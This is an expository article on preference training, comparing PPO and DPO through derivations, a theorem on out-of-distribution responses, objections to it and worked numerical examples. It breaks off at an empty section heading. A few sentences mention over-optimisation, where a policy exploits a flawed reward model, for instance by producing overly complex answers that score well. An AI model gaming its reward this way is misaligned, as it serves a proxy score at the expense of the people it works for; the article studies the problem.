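# Why DPO can trail PPO on benchmarks: responses outside the preference data, and iterative DPO as a remedy

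## How preference training works with PPO and with DPO

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between responses. It follows pretraining, which teaches the model to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches it to imitate good demonstrations. Preference training starts from the resulting SFT model. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on the comparisons, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores, usually with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

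By early 2024, DPO often produced the best results on academic benchmarks, but the best-known products, ChatGPT and Claude, were said to use PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) opened *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* with this puzzle. They claimed that DPO can produce models that favour responses its data never covered, and that iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on fresh samples, only partly fixes this. They also claimed that well-tuned PPO beats both methods in dialogue and competitive programming.

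The training of the commercial products is less well documented than that of the academic models. The closest full account for ChatGPT describes its predecessor, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). For Claude, Xu and colleagues cite only the web address of the chat service. Commercial models also differ from academic ones in size, data and labelling budget, so the mismatch alone is weak evidence about the algorithms.

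### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with two responses, one labelled chosen ($y_w$, the winner) and the other rejected ($y_l$, the loser). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, while the rejected one advises the student just to say they were busy. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that labels can come from human annotators, another language model, or votes on public forum posts.

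A label records only which response won. To get from wins to a measure of quality, both methods usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability of a win at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_w)}{\exp r(x,y_w) + \exp r(x,y_l)} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. A response whose reward is one unit higher wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of two units raises that to 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a picture of a noisy judge: the annotator perceives each reward with independent random error of a particular shape (the Gumbel distribution) and picks whichever looks larger. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Add ten to the reward of every response to a prompt and no predicted choice changes, a fact on which the derivation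 of DPO depends.

RLHF fits this model with a neural network $r_\phi$. Developers often start from the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the dataset of pairs $\mathcal{D}$. The loss falls as the network scores chosen responses further above rejected ones. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings of model outputs on 33,000 prompts. The resulting network will score any text at all, but the loss has tested its scores only on responses in the dataset.

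### The RLHF objective and its optimum

In the second stage the language model plays the part of a policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. The aim is a policy that earns high reward while staying close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

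The second term is the reverse KL divergence, averaged over the policy's own samples. It grows when the policy often produces responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The constant $\beta > 0$ sets its weight. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since the policy could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason concerns over-optimisation, in which true quality declines as training pushes a policy further towards an imperfect proxy. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the same reason for the penalty when describing how OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

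This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, a little algebra turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

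Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal probabilities are about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With $\beta = 0.1$, the third response has a probability of more than 99.9%. Because the reweighting multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, a response with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

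Computing $\pi^*$ directly is infeasible for a language model because the partition function $Z(x)$, which normalises it, sums over every possible response to the prompt. PPO approaches $\pi^*$ by repeatedly sampling responses and adjusting the model based on their rewards. DPO rearranges the equation for $\pi^*$ so that $Z(x)$ cancels.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Take logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

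$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Any reward function can thus take this form, written in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Now put the expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, the subtraction removes it, and what remains is

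$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is unknown, so the last move is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and choose the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed labels most likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

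where $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ is short for $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. This is the reward model's loss again, with $\hat r_\theta$ standing where $r_\phi$ stood. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r_\theta$ the implicit reward, hence their subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

Each training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, weighting the pair by $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly then gain weight, while pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin get almost none. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline that raised one probability and lowered the other without this weighting,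 the model responded to summarization requests by repeating the same word.

*Direct Preference Optimization* claims that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF without loss of generality. The supporting theorem groups reward functions into classes whose members differ by a term that depends only on the prompt. All members of a class predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. The theorem establishes that every class contains a reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and a further proposition establishes that it contains only one. Writing the reward in terms of a policy therefore rules out no pattern of preferences that Bradley–Terry allows. The theorem rests on what the main text calls "mild assumptions", which the appendix gives as $\beta > 0$ and a reference policy that gives every possible response a probability above zero.

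The theorem covers which rewards a policy can express and which policy is best for each of them. It doesn't show whether a policy that DPO fits to a finite set of pairs resembles the one PPO would reach from the same pairs, and Rafailov and colleagues listed out-of-distribution behaviour among their open questions. In their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did better than PPO, and its summaries of Reddit posts won about 61% of comparisons with human-written references, against 57% for PPO.

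### One step of PPO

PPO predates chat assistants. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is applied to text, each token (a word or part of one) is an action, and the prompt plus the tokens so far are the situation in which the policy acts. One training step works as follows.

1. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. These prompts need no labels; InstructGPT's PPO stage used 31,000 of them.
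2. The reward model gives each finished response a single score.
3. The training program subtracts the KL penalty. At each token this is $\beta$ times the log of the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy.
4. A further network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is how much better things turned out than that estimate.
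5. The program updates the policy so that tokens with a positive advantage become likelier and tokens with a negative one less likely, within a limit on how far the update may go.

The fourth item needs a formula, because the score arrives only at the end of a response and somebody has to share out the credit. The usual method, generalised advantage estimation, first computes a one-token surprise, $\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Here $R_t$ is the reward at token $t$ after the penalty, and $V(s_t)$ is the value model's estimate for the text so far. It then adds up the current and later surprises with shrinking weights:

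$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Xu and colleagues set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1. The sum then reduces to the total reward from this token to the end of the response, minus the value model's prediction.

The limit in the fifth item gives PPO its character. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that drew the sample. PPO maximises

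$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big],$$

with $\epsilon = 0.2$ as a typical value. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, the objective stops rewarding any increase once the update has lifted it to 0.12. For a token with a negative advantage the gain ends at 0.08. The minimum makes the rule one-sided: a change in the harmful direction still counts in full.

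Clipping lets the program reuse one batch of samples for several passes without a destructively large change to the policy. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on policy changes. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from the same objective, which it sets out to replace.

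Clipping keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself, but many small steps can still take it far from where it started. The KL penalty discourages it from moving away from the reference policy throughout training. Xu and colleagues attribute much of PPO's earlier weakness on benchmarks to settings other than these two, including advantage normalisation.

### What each method samples, and where the restraint acts

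PPO is an online method, which means it trains on responses that the current policy has just generated. If the policy starts to drift towards strange responses, they appear in the next batch, where they receive a score and a KL penalty. Basic DPO is offline. It trains on a fixed set of preference pairs without generating any responses during training.

PPO and DPO therefore use the reference policy differently, although both start from the same objective. PPO estimates the reverse KL from the policy's own samples. DPO has no separate penalty term, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes its KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. The DPO loss contains the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ only at $y_w$ and $y_l$. The probability of any other response can change only indirectly, through the network's shared parameters and the requirement that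 probabilities sum to one. The theorem of Xu and colleagues starts from this lack of direct control over other responses.

However, PPO relies on a reward model, rather than people, to score its new samples. The reward model is trained on a fixed set of pairs, so it may be wrong about responses unlike those in its data. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy and training a new reward model, but most of the comparison data in their paper came from the SFT models.

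Rafailov and colleagues also addressed the match between data and policy. In their recipe, the reference policy writes both responses in each pair, so the data cover what the model tends to say when training begins. Developers who reuse a public dataset often lack the model that produced it. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that model as the reference policy, which narrows the mismatch.

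DPO is easier to run than PPO. A standard PPO run uses four networks (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model) and spends much of its time generating text. DPO uses only the policy and the reference policy, and generates no text. Ivison and colleagues say this saves computation, time and engineering effort, but has the possible drawback that the policy explores less because the data is static.

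### The test sets and the measures

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on four public datasets.

- HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant responses, collected to make models helpful and harmless.
- SafeRLHF has over 30,000 entries with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues merged the two: the more helpful response wins if both are safe, and otherwise the safer one wins.
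- APPS sets programming problems at introductory, interview and competition level, with test cases that check the model's code.
- CodeContests is a harder collection of competitive programming problems. Xu and colleagues used only Python on it.

The programming datasets need no learned reward model. For PPO on APPS, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test case and 0 otherwise. DPO used correct programs as the chosen responses and incorrect programs as the rejected ones.

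Win rate, the main measure for dialogue, is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to a rival's. In their main comparisons, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge on 100 randomly drawn prompts. They asked it about each pair of responses twice, swapping the order, and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. With 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better. In their check, human raters agreed with GPT-4 about 60% of the time, which is close to the 65% rate at which people agreed with each other in one comparison by Rafailov and colleagues.

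For SafeRLHF, safety rate is the share of responses that the dataset's official evaluation model classifies as safe. The programming datasets use pass@k and k@n. Pass@k is the proportion of problems that a model solves when it may generate k programs for each. For k@n, the model generates n programs, the public tests in the problem description filter them, and k are submitted to the hidden tests. For example, 10@1k means 1,000 generated programs and 10 submissions.

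## The argument that DPO can favour responses outside its data

A policy affects the DPO loss only through the probabilities it gives to the responses in the preference pairs. It can therefore fit every pair and still give most of its probability to other responses. Xu and colleagues formalised this in a theorem with a three-response example, and concluded that DPO is prone to producing policies that favour out-of-distribution responses.

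A response can be "out of distribution" because it is missing from the preference pairs, so no label applies to it directly. This is true of almost every possible response, since a dataset holds only a few per prompt. The term can also mean that a response has a probability of exactly zero under the reference policy. The reverse KL penalty becomes infinite if the trained policy gives such a response any probability, so RLHF with finite rewards can never select it. The key response in the example of Xu and colleagues has both properties, and most of the objections concern its zero probability.

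### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 4.1 of Xu and colleagues compares two sets of policies for the same dataset. The set $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$ contains the policies that RLHF can reach by training a reward model to the lowest possible loss on the preference pairs and then maximising the RLHF objective against it. The set $\Pi_{\text{DPO}}$ contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss. The theorem states that $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$ is a proper subset of $\Pi_{\text{DPO}}$, which means that every policy RLHF can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but RLHF cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it.

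In the proof, "PPO" stands for the exact optimum $\pi^*$ of the RLHF objective. It leaves out the PPO algorithm's clipping, sampling and value model. The theorem describes which policies each objective permits, but not which of them a training run will produce.

The first half of the proof shows that DPO's set contains RLHF's. Take any policy $\pi$ and compute its implicit reward, $\hat r_\pi = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The DPO loss of the policy is by construction the reward-model loss of $\hat r_\pi$, so no policy can have a lower DPO loss than the best reward model has on the same pairs. Next, take a reward model $r^*$ that attains the lowest loss and build the optimal policy for it. The implicit reward of that policy is

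$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = r^*(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term cancels in the loss, as it does in the derivation of DPO. The policy therefore has the same loss as $r^*$, which is the lowest any policy can have. RLHF produces this same policy from $r^*$, so every RLHF solution minimises the DPO loss.

RLHF can exploit errors in a reward model, for instance by producing overly complex answers that score well. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO does not escape this problem by dropping the reward model, because any policy that RLHF learns this way also minimises the DPO loss.

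### Three responses and one comparison

For the second half, a single example is enough. Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The dataset contains one pair, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$. If the trained policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the equal reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss is

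$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when $b = 0$, for any positive value of $a$. The remaining probability, $1-a$, goes to $y_3$, which does not appear in the formula. Xu and colleagues give the example of the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9). It has the same zero loss as (1, 0, 0), but nine times out of ten it produces $y_3$, about which the data contain no information.

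RLHF can approach (1, 0, 0) but not (0.1, 0, 0.9), because the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero. In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues add a faulty reward model that scores the three responses 1, 0 and 10. The KL term still keeps the policy away from $y_3$.

A larger set of solutions is not necessarily worse. The example does not specify how good $y_3$ is, and if $y_3$ were the best answer, (0.1, 0, 0.9) might be the better policy. But the loss does not favour either policy, so which one training produces depends on the network, its starting point and the optimiser.

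### Equal loss at different distances from the reference

The loss can also fail to distinguish between policies when the reference policy gives every response some probability. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, with $\beta = 0.1$, and the data again contain one pair in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$. The table compares two policies with the reference. Reverse KL is in nats (natural-logarithm units).

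| Policy | $y_1$ (chosen) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (uncovered) | DPO loss | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Near | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Far | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.86 |

Both trained policies make the chosen response three times as likely as the rejected one. The loss here depends only on that ratio, so both policies have the same loss, $\log(1 + (1/3)^{0.1}) \approx 0.64$. The near policy resembles the reference, but the far policy almost always produces the uncovered response, and its reverse KL is more than twelve times the near policy's.

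An objective with an explicit KL penalty would distinguish the two policies. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is about 0.015 for the near policy and about 0.19 for the far policy. The far policy is therefore better under the RLHF objective only if the reward model scores $y_3$ highly enough to offset the larger penalty.

### When the two sets of solutions coincide

The theorem's word "proper" depends on the zero in the reference policy. Suppose instead that the reference gives every response some probability, and that the reward model can represent any reward function. Take any policy that minimises the DPO loss and gives every response a positive probability. Its implicit reward is then a finite number for every response, and it attains the lowest possible reward-model loss, since the two losses are equal. Optimising the RLHF objective against that reward gives

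$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r_\pi}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \pi,$$

which is the original policy. Every such DPO solution is therefore also an RLHF solution for some reward model that fits the pairs, and the two sets coincide.

Rafailov and colleagues assumed a reference policy that gives every possible response a positive probability, so their theorem does not cover the three-response example. Language models normally meet this condition. As *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) points out, a reference language model calculates probabilities with the softmax function, which makes them all positive.

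For example, the far policy in the table has implicit rewards of about −0.20 for $y_1$, −0.31 for $y_2$ and 0.22 for $y_3$. A reward model with these scores fits the pair exactly as well as the policy does, and RLHF with that model leads to the same bad policy. The model scores the uncovered response $y_3$ about 0.53 above the rejected response $y_2$ and 0.42 above the chosen response $y_1$. Under Bradley–Terry, the 0.42 gap implies that $y_3$ would beat $y_1$ about 60% of the time.

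A small $\beta$ magnifies even a moderate error like this one. Suppose $y_3$ is in fact no better than the rejected response. A reward model that scored the two equally, and kept the same gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$, would lead to a policy of about (0.71, 0.24, 0.05). Raising the score of $y_3$ by 0.53 multiplies its odds by $\exp(0.53/0.1)$, or roughly 200, and increases its probability from 5% to 92%.

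The protection in Xu and colleagues' slides is similarly fragile. Their reward model scored $y_3$ at 10 and the chosen response at 1. If the reference probability of $y_3$ is $10^{-30}$ instead of zero, and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives almost all its probability to $y_3$, because the exponential of the reward outweighs the tiny reference probability. Values like $10^{-30}$ are ordinary for whole responses. A 100-token response in which each token has a probability of one half has a probability of about $8\times10^{-31}$.

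In practice, PPO would be very unlikely to reach that optimum, because it would not sample a response with a probability of $10^{-30}$ in any realistic run. Training on similar responses could still gradually raise that probability. Some of PPO's protection may come from its initial policy and the responses it samples, which the theorem leaves out.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) nevertheless describes the solution spaces of RLHF and DPO as very different, because DPO evaluates a policy only on responses drawn from the dataset. This is compatible with the result above. RLHF has exactly one optimum for a fixed reward function, while the DPO loss can have many minimisers. But the set $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$ in the theorem covers every reward model that fits the pairs, and those reward models can differ on responses outside the dataset as much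 as DPO's policies can.

Zeng and colleagues make the corresponding point about reward learning. In general, more than one reward function maximises the likelihood of the labels, although fixing the reward of one reference response can make the solution unique. In the three-response case, setting the reward of $y_1$ to zero determines the reward of $y_2$ from their comparison, but the reward of $y_3$ remains undetermined unless the data also compare $y_3$ with $y_1$ or $y_2$.

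With enough comparisons, DPO would no longer be free to favour responses outside its data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum when the reference policy and the distribution from which compared responses are sampled both give every response a positive probability. This result is for the population loss, which is averaged over that sampling distribution rather than over a finite dataset. A real dataset leaves out nearly all possible responses, even when the process that generated it could have produced them.

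The proof also needs its other premise, an unrestricted model, because its first half builds a policy from the best reward model, and the policy network must be able to represent that policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a three-response example in which a restricted policy can learn the wrong reward even from unlimited preference data, depending on how often each pair of responses appears. With restricted networks, RLHF may therefore find policies that don't minimise the DPO loss, so even the theorem's claim that one set contains the other can fail.

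### Noisy preferences and bounded errors

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) accept in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO may generate responses outside its data, but object to how Xu and colleagues constructed their example. They argue that the example assumes deterministic preferences and lets DPO's reward learning make arbitrarily large errors.

The objection about determinism follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. If $y_1$ always beats $y_2$, the difference between their rewards must be infinite. With true rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1, the better response could win at most 88% of the time. The example's reward-model loss, $\log(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite reward model minimises it. Strictly, the policy (1, 0, 0) is therefore a limit that RLHF approaches as the gap increases.

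A partial reply is that a finite dataset can look deterministic even when the underlying preferences are not. If each pair has only one label, the data do not show when another annotator would have chosen differently. An unrestricted policy trained long enough on such data will push the probability of the rejected response towards zero, as in the example.

More importantly, even with noisy labels, the loss still doesn't penalise probability placed on uncovered responses. If annotators compare $y_1$ with $y_2$ many times and prefer $y_1$ in about 53% of cases, the true reward gap is finite, at about 0.11. The near and far policies now both predict the preference rate exactly, so both minimise the loss exactly, yet one of them still produces the uncovered response 92% of the time.

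The objection about errors is that the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) has an implicit reward of minus infinity for $y_2$, which the data cover, and plus infinity for $y_3$. A learner that fitted the covered rewards accurately would not return this policy. Song and colleagues replace the example with one in which DPO still fails even though the implicit reward is nearly correct on covered responses.

They also concede that RLHF fails on the same kind of example if the learned reward of $y_3$ can grow without limit. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during online training. DPO has no comparable step for capping its implicit reward, which is a log-ratio of probabilities.

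Capping rewards rules out infinite scores but does little about moderate ones. The reward model that led to the far policy gave scores between about −0.31 and 0.22, which a clip at −1 and 1 would not change. In that case, RLHF depends on the reward model's score for a response that no annotator compared with anything.

These objections still leave a narrower claim, that the DPO loss has no term for uncovered responses and so does not directly stop their probability from rising. RLHF does evaluate the uncovered responses that its policy samples, using a reward score and a KL penalty. How well this works depends on whether the reward model gives them reasonable scores and on how strong the penalty is.

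Xu and colleagues say the root cause is the narrow coverage of the preference data, which affects both DPO and PPO. A reward model may score an unseen response too highly, while DPO may shift probability towards it directly. They attribute PPO's advantage to the KL penalty on the responses it samples. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes more of the problem to the form of the loss, rather than only to the use of offline data. The two explanations are compatible, since either wider data or an additional term in the loss could constrain responses that the DPO loss currently leaves unconstrained.

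### Which solution training finds

Training won't necessarily reach a bad policy just because the loss permits it. In the simplest case, the policy stores a separate score for each response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. With the DPO gradient given in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), each step then raises the chosen response's score, lowers the rejected response's score by the same amount and leaves all other scores unchanged.

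If such a policy starts at the reference (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and is trained until the chosen response is three times as likely as the rejected one, it ends at about (0.68, 0.23, 0.09). Its loss is 0.64, the same as for the near and far policies, but the uncovered response has become slightly less likely.

A different starting point can reverse this. With reference probabilities of 0.1 for the chosen response, 0.8 for the rejected one and 0.1 for the uncovered one, the same amount of training gives about (0.24, 0.63, 0.14). The rejected response loses a lot of probability, and the uncovered response gains some of it even though its own score has not changed. A response can therefore gain probability even when the model generalises without error.

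A language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so a training step that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) studies this with a bag-of-words policy, in which the probability of a response depends only on how often each word occurs in it. DPO moves this policy's probability away from the chosen response and towards sequences made up only of the words that most distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one.

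For example, suppose the chosen response is "yes you can" and the rejected one is "no you can't". Training raises the scores of "yes" and "can", lowers those of "no" and "can't", and leaves the score of "you" unchanged because it occurs in both. After enough training, "yes yes yes" is more likely than "yes you can", because all three of its words have gained score, compared with only two in the chosen response. The probability of the chosen response eventually approaches zero, while the DPO loss keeps falling.

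This example does not require any reference probability to be zero. However, a reward model based on the same word counts would learn the same preference for "yes yes yes", and exact RLHF against it would produce the same policy. RLHF would do better only if its reward model generalised differently from the policy or if training stopped earlier.

### Synthetic tests

Xu and colleagues tested the theorem on a small artificial problem with 8 prompts and 8 possible responses. They paired each prompt with one optimal response, so that the correct answers lay on the diagonal of an 8-by-8 grid. They generated random preference pairs consistent with those answers, leaving many responses to each prompt out of the data. The policy and the reward model were small neural networks.

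Both DPO and the reward model gave high values to some responses not covered by the preference data. In the case Xu and colleagues single out, DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 under the reference model to 0.23. PPO gave the highlighted responses low probabilities and learned the optimal policy, even though its reward model had made similar mistakes. Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's success to its explicit KL penalty.

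The test shows that the effect can occur when the reference probability is well above zero, a setting closer to real language models than the three-response example. It is weak evidence of how often the effect occurs or how much harm it does. The grid has only 64 prompt-response combinations, and the researchers chose the case with published numbers because the probability rose. An average over all uncovered responses would be better evidence.

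The comparison with PPO also depends on $\beta$ and on the particular reward model. Raising the probability from 0.11 to 0.23 corresponds to an implicit reward of $0.74\beta$, or 0.07 if $\beta$ is 0.1. Exact RLHF could reach the same probability if its separate reward model had an error of that size. PPO's success on the grid shows that its penalty was strong enough to contain this reward model's errors.

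Song and colleagues did report an average, for a larger problem with one prompt and 500 responses. They drew each response's true reward at random between −10 and 10, and generated 10,000 preference pairs using only the first 250 responses. They treated the responses as independent, so data about one gave no information about another. Over 5,000 training steps, DPO increased the mean probability of the 250 responses missing from the data, even though the data gave no information about their rewards.

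The DPO loss alone cannot produce this result. Suppose each response has its own softmax score, training starts from a uniform distribution, and the updates are plain gradient steps. Then the scores of responses outside the data never change. The scores of responses in the data spread apart around a fixed average, which increases the sum of their exponentials and so lowers the total probability of responses outside the data. The rise that Song and colleagues observed must therefore depend on a different starting point, parameterisation or optimiser.

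## How much the preference data must cover

The DPO loss does not prevent responses outside the preference data from gaining probability, so the outcome of training depends on how much the data cover. Reinforcement learning theory measures this with coverage coefficients, which bound how much more likely a response can be under a policy than in the data. Song and colleagues used two such coefficients to argue that DPO needs broader data than RLHF. Their analysis assumes that the reference policy generated the responses in the pairs, so $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is also the distribution of responses in the data.

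### Global and local coverage

Global coverage requires a single constant to hold for every policy:

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad\text{for all } \pi.$$

If "all $\pi$" includes policies that always give the same response, the reference policy must give every possible response, good or bad, a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$.

Local KL-ball coverage limits the same ratio, but only for policies near the reference:

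$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}} \quad\text{for all } \pi \text{ with } \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{kl}}.$$

The data must cover whatever a policy could produce while staying within $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}$ of the reference. With reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the global constant is 10, because a policy could always give the third response. Within a reverse KL of 0.15 nats, a policy can give that response a probability of at most about 0.30, so the local constant is about 3.

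The advantage shrinks for long responses. If a response has a reference probability of $10^{-30}$, which is ordinary for about 100 tokens, the global constant is at least $10^{30}$. A policy within 1 nat of the reference can still give that response a probability of about 1.6%, so the local constant is at least $1.6\times10^{28}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on KL keeps the ratio of policy to reference probability finite, but that the ratio can still grow exponentially with the limit, so they have to assume that the local constant is reasonably small.

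### An accurate implicit reward with a bad policy

In their repaired version of the three-response example, Song and colleagues assume that DPO has learned its implicit reward well on the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,Z(x)} - r^*(x,y)\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}.$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward and $Z(x)$ is the partition function. Their Proposition 4.1 states that if global coverage fails, some policy meets this condition and still has $J(\pi) = -\infty$, where $J$ is the RLHF objective computed with the true reward.

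For example, suppose the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and both covered responses have a true reward of 0. The optimal policy is then the reference, with $Z = 1$. If DPO's implicit reward is 0.1 too low on each covered response, then $\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}} = 0.01$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this error multiplies each covered response's probability by $e^{-0.1/0.1} = e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. Each falls from 0.5 to about 0.18, and the remaining 0.63 goes to the uncovered response.

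The two errors are equal, so the difference between the two implicit rewards is correct and the policy minimises the DPO loss. Reducing the error to 0.01 would still leave 9.5% of the probability on the uncovered response.

The infinite loss comes entirely from the KL term. If true rewards lie between −1 and 1, the expected reward can fall by at most 0.63 in this example. The loss is also infinite only because the reference probability is exactly zero, which a softmax model never gives. With $10^{-30}$ in place of zero, the policy's reverse KL is about 43 nats and its penalty is about 4.3, more than twice the range of rewards.

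Song and colleagues proved a similar result for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. They conjectured that the result extends to other offline methods that train directly on preference pairs.

### Regret bounds for DPO and RLHF

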